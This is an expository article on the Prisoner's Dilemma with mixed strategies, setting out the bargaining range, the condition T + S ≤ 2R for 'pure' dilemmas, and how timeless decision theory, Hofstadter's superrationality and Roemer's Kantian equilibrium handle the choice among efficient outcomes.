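# Bargaining in the Prisoner's Dilemma with mixed strategies, and the first-mover problem in timeless decision theory

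## The Prisoner's Dilemma and agents that predict each other

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker named it and gave it the story of a prosecutor who tempts two prisoners in separate cells to confess against each other.

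Much of the literature since then is about whether rational players can reach mutual cooperation at all. A smaller discussion, which began online in 2009, is about agents that predict each other well enough to cooperate, and what terms they would cooperate on when each wants slightly better terms than the other wants to give. It grew out of timeless decision theory (TDT), a theory of rational choice by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher.

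### The game and its terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry calls the payoff each player gets when both cooperate the reward, R, and the payoff each gets when both defect the punishment, P. When only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The running example has T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

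| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 5 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

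The payoffs must include everything a player cares about, or they describe a different game. A prisoner who would feel guilty about sending a friend to jail may prefer mutual silence to walking free alone, and then faces no dilemma. To remove such feelings, Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) pits humanity against a machine that values only paperclips, over a substance that can either cure a fatal disease or be made into paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and yields two paperclips. If only humanity defects, it saves three billion people and the machine gets nothing. If both defect, one billion people are saved and the machine gets one paperclip. Hardly anyone feels obliged to let the machine have its two paperclips. The example also matters for bargaining, because if a player prefers even splits, the payoffs already include that preference, and nobody may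 count it again when choosing among outcomes.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a choice of probabilities over moves, which in this game comes down to one number, the probability of cooperating. Suppose Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, each using a private randomising device. Row's expected payoff is the average of the four cells, weighted by how often each comes up:

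5pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 6(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 5q − p

The short form on the right, which is this simple because T − R and P − S both equal 1 in the running example, shows the dilemma. Row's cooperation lowers Row's payoff by 1, however likely Column is to cooperate, while Column's cooperation raises it by 5. Row controls only p, and so sets it to zero. Randomising alone therefore doesn't defeat the dominance argument.

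An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, if no player can gain from it without another losing. Mutual defection is inefficient. Mutual cooperation is efficient because the two expected payoffs add up to 2 + 4p + 4q, which is never more than 10, so one player can get more than 5 only if the other gets less. The lopsided outcomes (6, 0) and (0, 6) are also efficient, since any change would hurt the player who gets 6. Efficiency is a weak requirement, and with mixed strategies a whole range of outcomes meets it.

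A player's security level is the highest payoff the player can guarantee whatever the other does. Cooperating with probability p guarantees only 1 − p, because the other may defect for certain, so the security level is 1, the payoff of mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that choosing moves by their worst case makes most sense in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not such a game, but the security level is still a floor, since a player who can guarantee 1 by defecting has no reason to accept an arrangement worth less.

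### Newcomb's Problem and two ways of counting consequences

The dominance argument assumes that a player may hold the other's move fixed while comparing options. The physicist William Newcomb devised an older puzzle about whether this is legitimate when the other player is a good predictor, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a superintelligent Predictor that sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds a thousand dollars. Box B is opaque. You may take both boxes or only box B. The Predictor put a million dollars in box B if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. It has already moved on to its next game, and you have watched it get a thousand such predictions right.

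Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they bring about. Nothing you do now can change what is in box B, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so you take both. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what they are evidence for, and taking only box B is strong evidence that it contains the million. With a Predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000, the evidential expectation is $999,000 for one box and $2,000 for both. Causal theorists agree that one-boxers end up richer, but they answer that the Predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, as it might have chosen to reward people who believe that the sky is green.

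The philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb Problems "side by side, one per prisoner". The running example has exactly this structure. Row's payoff can be written as 5q + (1 − p). The 5 is the content of the opaque box, which is there if Column cooperates, and the 1 is the sum Row is sure to get by defecting. Each player chooses in one Newcomb Problem and fills the opaque box in the other.

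An evidential theorist therefore cooperates when the two moves are correlated strongly enough. The expected value of cooperating is 5 times the probability that Column cooperates given that Row does, and the expected value of defecting is 1 plus 5 times the probability that Column cooperates given that Row defects. Cooperating is better if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.2. A causal theorist defects even against an exact replica, because their own move does not cause the replica's.

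### What timeless decision theory changes

Like causal decision theory, TDT judges choices by their consequences, but it changes what the agent thinks it is choosing. TDT treats a decision as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place. In Newcomb's Problem, the computation runs both in the chooser's head and in the Predictor's simulation of the chooser. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summarizes the theory as advice to choose as though one controlled the logical output of that abstract computation.

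The agent first supposes that its computation returns "both boxes". It fills in that answer everywhere the computation runs, and finds that box B is empty and it gets a thousand dollars. It then does the same for "only box B" and finds that it gets a million. It returns the answer with the better result. The case that worries the causal theorist, in which box B is full and the chooser takes both boxes, cannot occur because one computation would have to give two different outputs.

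This resembles evidential reasoning, but a medical example shows the difference. Suppose that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A second study finds a gene that causes both the abscesses and the urge to chew. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among people without it, 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore lowers the death rate in both groups. A simple evidential theorist still avoids gum, because chewing it is evidence of having the gene. A TDT agent chews, because its choice can't affect whether it has the gene. People who reason as it does run the same decision computation, but that computation doesn't determine who carries the gene. TDT takes account of correlations that come from shared computation, but not those that come from a common cause the agent's choice doesn't affect.

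In the running example, suppose two TDT agents each know that the other runs the same computation on the same problem, seen from the other side. Each agent gets 5 if the computation returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect". The payoffs 6 and 0 are again impossible, because one computation would have to return two different outputs. The computation therefore returns "cooperate", and both agents cooperate.

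A commenter on Yudkowsky's work objected to this step because two players with identical strategies need not make identical moves if the strategies are random, just as two fair coins need not land alike. This is true, but it doesn't change the conclusion here. If the computation returns a probability of cooperating, then p and q are equal and each player expects 1 + 4p, which is highest when p is 1. Both agents therefore have reason to cooperate with certainty, in which case their moves will match.

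A TDT agent still defects against an opponent who will cooperate no matter what, and gets 6. To cooperate, it also needs more than a vague feeling of kinship with the other player. Another commenter found the step from "X is like me" to "X will decide as I do" tenuous for human beings. The reply was that the theory is meant mainly for AI systems dealing with each other, which might be able to check how alike they are. Causal theorists still dispute TDT, because the theories differ on what would have happened if the agent had decided otherwise. Yudkowsky concedes that no observation can settle this for his theory or its rivals. Someone who sides with the causal theorists can still ask what TDT agents would do if somebody built them.

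Later theories kept the core idea that an agent chooses the output of a computation wherever it runs. Updateless decision theory, which goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), applies this idea to whole policies, fixed without regard to what the agent has since observed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later restated the idea as functional decision theory, in terms of the mathematical function that the agent's decision computes.

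### Where the theory stops

In July 2009, before he had published timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky described a limit of his argument in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that TDT works only where the other agent's decision can be treated as a function of one's own choice alone.

Newcomb's Problem meets this condition because the puzzle stipulates that your choice is the only thing about you that affects the Predictor's move. Parfit's Hitchhiker, the post's opening example, also meets it. You are dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is expert at reading faces offers to take you to town if you will pay $100 on arrival. Once in town, you will have no selfish motive to pay. The driver can tell whether you will pay, and takes you if you will and leaves without you if you won't. In both problems, you can list what the other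 agent does for each choice you might make, compare the results and choose.

The problem is harder to formalize when two players, A and B, are predicting each other. Predicting B's move alone doesn't help A decide, since A gains 1 by defecting whichever move B makes. But the way B's move depends on A's could give A a reason to cooperate. Since each player has two moves, there are four possible ways.

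| How B responds to A's predicted move | A's payoff from cooperating | A's payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates regardless | 5 | 6 |
| Defects regardless | 0 | 1 |
| Makes the same move | 5 | 1 |
| Makes the opposite move | 0 | 6 |

A should cooperate only if B will match its move. But if B can take A's cooperation as given, B does better to defect and get 6. The standard analysis of the sequential game confirms this. When the second player can choose any of the four responses, both players still defect in the only Nash equilibrium.

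B benefits from matching only if A would stop cooperating with a B that did not match. So B's decision has to depend on A's rule for responding to B, instead of on A's move. A likewise has to work out whether B would still match if A's rule changed, which depends on how B responds to A's rule for responding to B. This creates a regress in which each agent has to consider the other's response to a rule that itself responds to a rule, and Yudkowsky had no general way to end it.

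In the symmetric game, he could avoid working through the levels of prediction if A can show that B, facing the same problem with the same reasoning, will make the same move. A's payoff then depends only on its own move, so A compares 5 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection. Another commenter objected that if this argument from symmetry is allowed, nobody needs TDT to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reply in the thread was that anyone can prove that two computations have the same output, but a causal decision theorist cannot use the proof when choosing, because the other's output is not an effect of their own. That seems right, but the solution still relies heavily on symmetry, and *Problems I Can't Solve* leaves open what agents with unequal positions or different options should do.

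Philosophers and game theorists had met the same difficulty when they tried to define strategies for players who can see each other's intentions. If one player adopts "do the same as the other" and the other adopts "do the opposite", no pair of moves satisfies both. If both adopt "do the same", two pairs do, and the strategies don't determine which one is played. Nigel Howard avoided this circularity by ranking the strategies in levels, so that each could refer only to strategies below it. Two levels up from the ordinary game, he found an equilibrium worth R to each player. In it, one player matches the other's move, and the other cooperates with a matcher and defects against everyone else. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the question of who decides which level to play and which player gets which role. Peter Danielson treated the players as computer programs that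 can read one another. Carelessly written programs can loop forever when they meet, each waiting for the other's answer, but he constructed some that cooperate with their own copies.

Such constructions suggest that the regress may be the smaller part of the problem. One commenter on the 2009 post had avoided it with a quine, a program that can reproduce its own text. Two such programs can compare texts and cooperate if they match. The commenter thought the asymmetric case was still hard because it is hard to divide the gains fairly, but that the same trick would work there if everybody accepted a division rule.

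The symmetric game also has that difficulty. Suppose B is ready to cooperate with certainty, and A predicts this and offers to cooperate with 90% probability. A's expected payoff is then 5.1 and B's is 4.5. B would prefer the 5 from mutual cooperation, but 4.5 is much better than the 1 B gets if they reach no agreement. B could also make A the same offer with the roles reversed. So even if the agents can cooperate, it remains unclear whose terms they will cooperate on.

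## How mixed strategies turn efficiency into a range

If the players in the running example can only cooperate or defect with certainty, they have nothing to bargain over. Both one-sided defections are efficient, but each gives one player 0, which is below the security level of 1. Mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome that gives both players at least that much, so the bargaining range is a single point. If the players can choose probabilities, the range becomes a continuum of outcomes, which Row and Column rank in opposite orders.

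### The range in the running example

If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, as before, their expected payoffs are:

Row: 1 + 5q − p

Column: 1 + 5p − q

If both players cooperate with probability below 1, each can raise their probability by the same small amount, say 0.01. Each player then loses 0.01 from their own extra cooperation and gains 0.05 from the other's, for a net gain of 0.04. An efficient play therefore needs at least one player who cooperates for certain.

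The reverse also holds: every play in which somebody cooperates for certain is efficient. To see this, add five times Row's expected payoff to Column's:

5(1 + 5q − p) + (1 + 5p − q) = 6 + 24q

The weighted sum depends only on q, not on Row's probability p, and it reaches its maximum of 30 when Column cooperates for certain. If some other play gave one player more and the other no less, its weighted sum would be above 30, which is impossible. So when Column cooperates for certain, the outcome is efficient whatever Row does. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, the outcome is also efficient whenever Row cooperates for certain.

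If Column always cooperates and Row defects with probability e, the concession probability, then q = 1 and p = 1 − e, and the two formulas give Row 5 + e and Column 5 − 5e. Column gets at least its security level of 1 only if e is at most 0.8.

| Row's probability of defecting (e) | Row's expected payoff | Column's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 3 |
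| 0.8 | 5.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |

The last row of the table is efficient but lies outside the bargaining range, because Column would do better by defecting. If the roles are swapped, Column can get up to 5.8 while Row gets 1. The range therefore runs from (5.8, 1) through (5, 5) to (1, 5.8).

Column loses five units for each unit Row gains. That rate depends partly on the units, since doubling all of Column's payoffs would turn the five into a ten without changing Column's preferences. We can avoid this problem by comparing each player's gain over mutual defection with what that player gains when both cooperate, which is 4. At Row's favourite end of the range, Row gains only 4.8, a fifth more, while Column gains nothing. Efficiency alone doesn't rule out this outcome, (5.8, 1), because any change that helped Column would hurt Row.

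On a graph with Row's payoff on the horizontal axis and Column's on the vertical axis, the four outcomes without randomising are the corners of a rhombus. Mutual defection is the lower left corner, at (1, 1), and mutual cooperation is the upper right corner, at (5, 5). The one-sided defections are the long tips, at (0, 6) and (6, 0). Each pair of probabilities corresponds to one point on or inside the rhombus, and the efficient outcomes are the two sides that meet at (5, 5). Row sometimes defects along the steep side, which ends at (6, 0), and Column sometimes defects along the shallow side, which ends at (0, 6). The two security levels exclude the far ends of these two sides, leaving the bargaining range as a line that bends sharply at mutual cooperation.

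### When mutual cooperation is itself efficient

Whether a mixture of outcomes beats mutual cooperation depends on how far apart the payoffs are, not just on their ranking, T > R > P > S.

T1, R1 and S1 denote Row's payoffs, and T2, R2 and S2 denote Column's, which may differ from Row's. If Row and Column move from mutual cooperation to defecting with small probabilities a and b, Row gains about a(T1 − R1) from its own defections and loses about b(R1 − S1) from Column's. Column gains about b(T2 − R2) and loses about a(R2 − S2). Both players defect at once with probability ab, which is negligible when a and b are small enough.

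Row comes out ahead if a/b is greater than (R1 − S1)/(T1 − R1). Column comes out ahead if a/b is less than (T2 − R2)/(R2 − S2). If there is any gap between these two bounds, the players can pick a ratio inside it and both do better than by cooperating for certain. There is no such gap exactly when:

(T1 − R1)(T2 − R2) ≤ (R1 − S1)(R2 − S2)

This rules out small joint departures from mutual cooperation, and the weighted-sum argument also rules out large ones. If Row's payoff has weight R2 − S2 and Column's has weight T1 − R1, mutual cooperation and Row's lone defection have equal weighted sums. Under the condition, the sum for Column's lone defection is no higher. The sum for mutual defection is lower whether or not the condition holds. A mixture of the four cells can't have a higher weighted sum than the best cell, so mutual cooperation is efficient, and so is every play in which Column cooperates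 for certain. Exchanging the players' roles shows the same for every play in which Row cooperates for certain. If both players sometimes defect, mutual defection has a positive probability, which puts the outcome below the efficient line. The result for the running example therefore holds for every Prisoner's Dilemma that meets the condition.

In the running example, the left side is 1 × 1 and the right side is 5 × 5, so the condition holds easily. With the other payoffs fixed, Row's temptation payoff could rise from 6 to 30 before mutual cooperation could become inefficient. Rescaling one player's payoffs multiplies both sides by the same number, so the condition doesn't require comparing Row's units with Column's.

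In a symmetric game, the condition reduces to T − R ≤ R − S, or T + S ≤ 2R. If a fair coin decided which player defects alone, each player's expected payoff would be (T + S)/2, and the condition holds when this is at most R. Two players who took turns defecting in a repeated game would also average (T + S)/2 each.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the same inequality and calls a dilemma that satisfies it "pure". This sense of the word is unrelated to pure strategies, which are moves made without randomising. The entry credits the point to Kuhn and Moresi, and notes that Kuhn applied it to moral philosophy in 1996. It names the symmetric version after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod, who used it in their work on the game. Kuhn was interested in whether universal cooperation is the best the players can do. For bargaining, it matters just as much that universal cooperation in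 a pure dilemma is only one of many outcomes that can't be improved on for both players.

The size of the temptation also affects how much is at stake. If T rises to 10 in the running example and the other payoffs stay the same, T + S equals 2R, so the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), with no bend at (5, 5). Each unit Row gains is a unit Column loses, as when two people divide a fixed sum. The bargaining range runs from (9, 1) to (1, 9). Mutual cooperation still gives each player 5, but Row can now hope for 4 more than that, compared with 0.8 before.

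### Private and shared randomisation

So far each player has used a private randomising device, such as a die that the other can't see. Players could also randomise jointly, using one coin toss to determine both moves. Whether this allows better outcomes depends on the efficiency condition.

In a pure dilemma, joint randomisation doesn't change the efficient outcomes. It can reach any average of the four cells, but the weighted-sum argument applies to all of those averages, so none of them improves on the plays in which somebody cooperates for certain. At most one player randomises in any efficient play, so a shared coin would have nothing to coordinate.

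If T is raised to 12, however, T + S exceeds 2R. If each player then privately defects with probability 0.1, each expects 0.81 × 5 + 0.09 × 12 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, or 5.14, which is more than the 5 from mutual cooperation. If a shared coin flip instead picks one player to defect alone, each expects 6. Private randomization yields less because the players sometimes both defect or both cooperate, which the shared coin prevents.

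The efficient set also changes shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the upper right boundary for private randomisation in such games as two straight segments joined by a curve. With T = 12, one player still cooperates for certain on each straight segment, while the other cooperates with probability two thirds or less. Along the curve, both players randomise, and their cooperation probabilities add up to 5/3. If the players randomise jointly, the boundary is instead the straight line on which their payoffs add up to 12.

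Agents who have no contact with each other can therefore reach the whole range in a pure dilemma by randomizing independently. In other dilemmas, they would need a shared source of randomness to reach the best outcomes. Two distant agents might both compute the same digit of π, which neither had looked up before, and use it as a coin flip. But they would still have to settle which of them defects when the digit is odd.

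### The comment that posed the problem

The range came up in the discussion of TDT as an objection to the idea that its agents would simply cooperate. In the thread under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asked what would happen if two skilled people each designed an AI and the AIs then played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without being able to read each other's source code. One step of his argument was that people who run TDT should cooperate within a group if everybody knows that a large enough share of the group runs it. The share must be larger if the remaining defectors could do more damage.

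A commenter disagreed with that step. The commenter had already argued that moving from causal decision theory to something like TDT means cooperation is no longer ruled out as irrational, but doesn't make it the answer. The right decision could still depend on what the players know about each other and how they know it. Another participant couldn't see why two TDT players would fail to cooperate under common knowledge, where each knows what the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The commenter gave mixed strategies as an example. The efficient plays are those in which one player cooperates with certainty and the other cooperates with some probability, and they correspond to different bargains between the players. The commenter had no solution to this bargaining problem, which they considered the same as the fairness problem and TDT's first-mover problem, but saw no good reason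 to expect the solution to be exactly pure cooperation.

The description of the efficient plays is mathematically correct for the running example and for every other pure dilemma. It needs the condition on payoffs, which the commenter didn't mention, and it fails in a symmetric game when T + S exceeds 2R. The commenter was also careful about what the example shows, which is that "they cooperate" doesn't yet specify an outcome. The example doesn't support the view that TDT agents would fall back on defecting, because one player always cooperates in an efficient play, which rules out mutual defection.

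TDT's own rule for the game also leaves the terms of cooperation open. In the general version given in the thread, a player cooperates if and only if doing so makes the other player's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. In the running example, "sufficiently" means by more than 0.2. Suppose that Row will cooperate with probability 1 − e if Column cooperates, and will defect if Column defects. Column's cooperation then raises the probability of Row's by 1 − e, which is more than 0.2 whenever e is below 0.8. Column's security level sets the same limit. The rule therefore has Column cooperate on any terms better than mutual defection, but doesn't determine which terms to hold out for.

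#### Is mixing there by default?

The commenter argued that requiring players to choose a definite move doesn't avoid the problem, because mixed strategies are present whether or not anyone allows them. The description of a game specifies some of what a player knows, such as the payoffs and what kind of agent the other player is. But any actual player knows much more, such as the time of day or a stray number in its memory. If its move depends on one of these extra facts, someone who has only the description can't tell what the move will be and has to give it a probability. For that person, the player has a mixed strategy, even if it follows a deterministic rule.

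This seems to describe correctly what the players could do. If Row defects whenever the seconds reading on its clock ends in 7, it has in effect chosen an e of 0.1. But the reading is random only to someone who can't see the clock. Suppose Column can see it, and defects whenever Row is about to. Both players then get 5 nine times out of ten and 1 the tenth time, an average of 4.6 each. Column does slightly better than the 4.5 it would get by always cooperating. Row does worse than the 5 it would get by ignoring the clock and always cooperating, so it has no reason to use the clock.

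Row can get 5.1 only if Column can predict Row's probability of defecting but not the move itself, or if Column adopts a policy of cooperating regardless of what it sees, as updateless decision theory sometimes recommends. Agents that predict each other perfectly, down to the last clock reading, don't meet the first condition. Column also sees only one move in a single game, and Row could defect whether e is 0.1 or 0.8, so the terms of a bargain have to be visible in the players' strategies.

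The claim about default mixing also has an exception for exact copies. As another comment in the thread noted, two agents can run the same algorithm and still make different moves, because the algorithm's output depends on each agent's state. That holds for most pairs, but if the agents' states are also identical, including their clock readings, their moves have to match. Such a pair can reach (5, 5), (1, 1), or some average of the two, but none of the lopsided outcomes in the range.

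Being able to mix also doesn't give players a reason to do it. A player can just as well follow the rule of cooperating whatever the clock reads. But the commenter's argument shows that a decision theory can't dismiss the other rules by leaving them off the list of options. If TDT agents always cooperate, the theory has to explain why they choose that over an e of 0.1.

#### Are the three problems one?

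In this game, the bargaining, fairness and first-mover problems all concern where in the range the players end up. But they are different questions, and their answers can conflict.

In game theory, a bargaining problem consists of the payoffs that the players can reach together and a disagreement point, which is what they get if they don't agree. The running example has both, so we can treat it as a bargaining problem even though nobody makes an offer. Later work on acausally correlated agents does this too. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents with different values in parts of a large universe that have no causal contact. Each can benefit by cooperating, because its cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere cooperate too. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem with incomplete information, in which the agents have to select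 a compromise while unsure of each other's values and circumstances.

The fairness problem is to say which outcome would be fair. Solving it would also solve the bargaining problem if both players followed the same fairness rule, such as Nash's, and each could tell that the other did. Otherwise, knowing which outcome is fair doesn't by itself explain why Row shouldn't press for more or why Column shouldn't give in. This is true even in the symmetric game, where few people would deny that (5, 5) is fair. Row would still prefer 5.7, and Column would still rather accept 1.5 than get 1 from mutual defection.

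The first-mover problem is about whose strategy comes first and who adapts to it. Suppose Row's comes first. Row can adopt a strategy of cooperating with a probability just above 0.2 if Column cooperates for certain, and defecting otherwise. Faced with this ultimatum, Column gets slightly more by cooperating than by refusing, and Row gets almost 5.8. If Column's strategy comes first, Column gets almost 5.8 instead. Knowing the order would therefore be enough to predict the outcome without any view about fairness, but the outcome would be near one end of the range, where few fairness rules would put it.

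A first-mover problem can also arise when the players have nothing to bargain over. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the players predict each other, whichever one adapts to the other wins. But any gain for one player is a loss for the other, so no agreement could make both better off.

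## The view that symmetry selects mutual cooperation

One answer to the bargaining problem is that two players who reason alike about a symmetric game will settle on the same probability of cooperating, so they can't reach a lopsided outcome. In the running example, both then choose p = 1, for the same reason as two agents that run the same TDT computation. On the payoff graph, the outcomes with equal probabilities form the diagonal from (1, 1) to (5, 5), which meets the bargaining range only at mutual cooperation.

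The argument also covers a player who wants to hold out for more. Suppose Row considers defecting with probability 0.1, hoping to get 5.1. If Column reasons the same way, both defect with probability 0.1 and each gets 4.6. Row might instead consider an ultimatum, in which Row cooperates 90% of the time if Column always cooperates and defects otherwise. Column then issues the same ultimatum, neither gives in, and each gets 1. Players who see this have no reason to hold out for more. Symmetry also means they don't have to work through an endless series of predictions about each other's predictions.

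### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this argument in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He compared it to arithmetic, where two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reasoning alone determines what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma, all rational players find the same move, and each only has to ask whether they would rather everyone cooperated or everyone defected. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way, rely on each other to do so, rely on each other to rely on it, and so on.

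He also tried the game on twenty friends. Each sent him one move, which he played against the moves of the other nineteen, with payoffs of $3 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection, and $5 and $0 when only one player defected. Everyone would have got $57 if all had cooperated. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six cooperators got $15 each. Some of the six hadn't followed the superrational argument. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to list him as a defector. The argument is about players who know that the others reason as they do, so the result doesn't refute it, but it suggests that a player can't assume this about clever people.

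Hofstadter also considered mixed strategies. If both players in his two-player game cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p is 1. But he assumed that both use the same p, and a player who wants 5.1 in the running example disputes that assumption.

There are two ways to defend the assumption. If the players are exact copies in the same state, their probabilities match whether or not there is a uniquely rational choice. If they are merely both rational, Hofstadter needs the stronger claim that only one choice is rational. His friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, denied this. Wolf called the game a paradox with no rational solution and said that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter objected that Wolf was not entitled to say "therefore" if logic gave no answer. That is a fair reply to Wolf, but it doesn't show that there is an answer. Every point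 in the bargaining range might be rational, in which case two rational players could aim for different points.

### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer has turned a similar idea into a formal theory. In *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2017), he considers symmetric games in which each player picks a number, such as a probability of cooperating. A simple Kantian equilibrium is the number that each player would most like everybody to pick. In the running example, it is p = 1.

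Roemer proves that this choice is efficient in any symmetric game where each player always gains when another player cooperates more. Suppose some other pair of probabilities gave one player more than the Kantian choice does, and the other no less. If the two probabilities were equal, both players would prefer that common probability to the Kantian one, which contradicts the definition. If they differed, the player who cooperated more would do even better if the other cooperated as much, so a common probability would again beat the Kantian one. In the running example, the Kantian choice is one of a continuum of efficient choices, so efficiency doesn't single it out. It stands out only because Roemer compares outcomes in which everybody does the same thing.

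Roemer justifies this comparison differently from Hofstadter. He thinks that Nash equilibrium, and so mutual defection, is the rational solution of a game that is truly played once. In his account, people ask the Kantian question when past experience or social convention has given them grounds to trust each other, and many do so because they think it is the right way to act.

*Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* (Curry and Roemer, 2012) models a large population whose members are matched at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some members are Kantians and the rest always defect, and whichever type earns more grows in number. If players can recognise each other's type, Kantians cooperate among themselves, defect against everyone else, and take over. If they can't, the Kantians either defect like the others or earn less and die out. So a player who reasons as a Kantian also needs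 evidence that the other player does.

### When equal probabilities mean mixing

Symmetry doesn't always select certain cooperation. Take a dilemma with T = 8, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects:

3p² + 8p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = −4p² + 6p + 1

Each player's expected payoff is highest at p = 3/4, where it is 3.25, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. Two superrational players would therefore each defect a quarter of the time.

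In any symmetric dilemma, the slope of the common payoff at p = 1 is 2R − (T + S). If T + S is greater than 2R, both players gain by cooperating slightly less often. Otherwise p = 1 is the best common choice. The same condition decides whether mutual cooperation is efficient, so symmetry selects cooperation with certainty in all pure dilemmas and no others. The formula in Curry and Roemer implies that the best common probability falls towards one half as the temptation grows, but never reaches it. So for dilemmas that aren't pure, the 2009 commenter was right to doubt that the solution would be exactly pure cooperation, even if the players are identical.

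With T = 8, the players could do better still by using a shared coin to choose which of them defects alone, which gives each an expected payoff of 4. But, as with the digit of π, they have to settle who defects on which result, and a perfectly symmetric game gives them no way to do so. If each chooses at random which result to defect on, half the time they choose the same one and then both defect or both cooperate, so the average falls to 3. They need labels, such as "Row" and "Column", and a convention that uses them. The symmetry that prevents a fight over unequal outcomes therefore also prevents the players from taking turns at them. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019) make a similar objection to simple Kantian equilibrium, which they think fails when efficient cooperation requires people to do different tasks.

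Randomizing independently can leave players much worse off than a shared lottery would. Hofstadter imagined an eccentric who offers a billion dollars to twenty people who can't communicate. If exactly one of them sends in their name, that person gets the money. Superrational players each roll a twenty-sided die and send in their name if it lands on one particular face. Exactly one name arrives about 38% of the time, so each player's chance of winning is just under 2%. A shared lottery would give each player a 5% chance.

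A player whose roll requires them to hold back may wonder why they should do so, since they would then have no chance of winning. Hofstadter answers that someone who would ignore an unwelcome roll never really decided to follow the die. The dilemma with T = 8 requires the same answer, because a player who rolls "cooperate" could always gain by defecting.

### What counts as symmetric

A later online discussion of TDT considered how alike the players have to be. One commenter doubted that TDT agents would always cooperate with each other, and expected them to sometimes choose other mixed strategies on the efficient frontier. The commenter thought they would cooperate if everything was symmetric, but regarded this as ordinary superrationality rather than anything special to TDT. Another participant thought this unfair, because an actual algorithm to which Hofstadter's argument applied would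 be a great advance.

Under the more exact condition reached in the discussion, the game must stay the same when the agents swap both their places in the game and their places in each other's utility functions at once. The second swap is needed because a utility function refers to particular things in the world. Row, for example, wants Row's payoff to be high. If the agents swapped places in the game but still cared about the payoffs of their old places, each would be playing for the other's benefit, which is a different game.

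In Yudkowsky's example of humanity and the paperclip machine, exchanging the players also means exchanging billions of lives for paperclips. The game is symmetric if both players rank the four outcomes in the corresponding order, provided they can only cooperate or defect. If they can randomise, the strength of their preferences matters too. Suppose humanity values each billion lives equally, while the machine cares less about a third paperclip than about a second. The two sides then weigh the same gamble differently, and the game isn't symmetric. So symmetry is harder to meet when the players can randomise, which is also when they need it to choose among efficient outcomes.

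Another participant worried that without exact symmetry, agents in a stronger bargaining position might extract concessions from weaker ones, or at least that nobody could yet prove they wouldn't. For instance, one kind of TDT agent might be more common in a population than another.

One reply was that agents who can read each other's code don't need to be the same, because each only needs to see that the other will cooperate if it does. This is a good answer to whether unlike agents can cooperate, and later work on programs that read each other supports it. But it drops the assumption that the agents are the same, which was what excluded lopsided outcomes. Row's program might respond to Column's cooperation by always cooperating or by cooperating only 90% of the time, and Column can read either program just as easily. The second program still gives Column 4.5 instead of 1.

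### A slightly asymmetric game

Suppose Row's temptation payoff in the running example rises from 6 to 6.1, and everything else stays the same. If the players can only cooperate or defect, the bargaining range is still the single point of mutual cooperation, so they don't need symmetry to find it.

If the players can randomise, the bargaining range remains, but the symmetry argument no longer excludes all but one point of it. Exchanging the players now changes the game, so a rational Row and a rational Column may have reason to choose different probabilities. Both would still prefer p = 1 if they had to use the same probability, but they no longer have a proof that they must.

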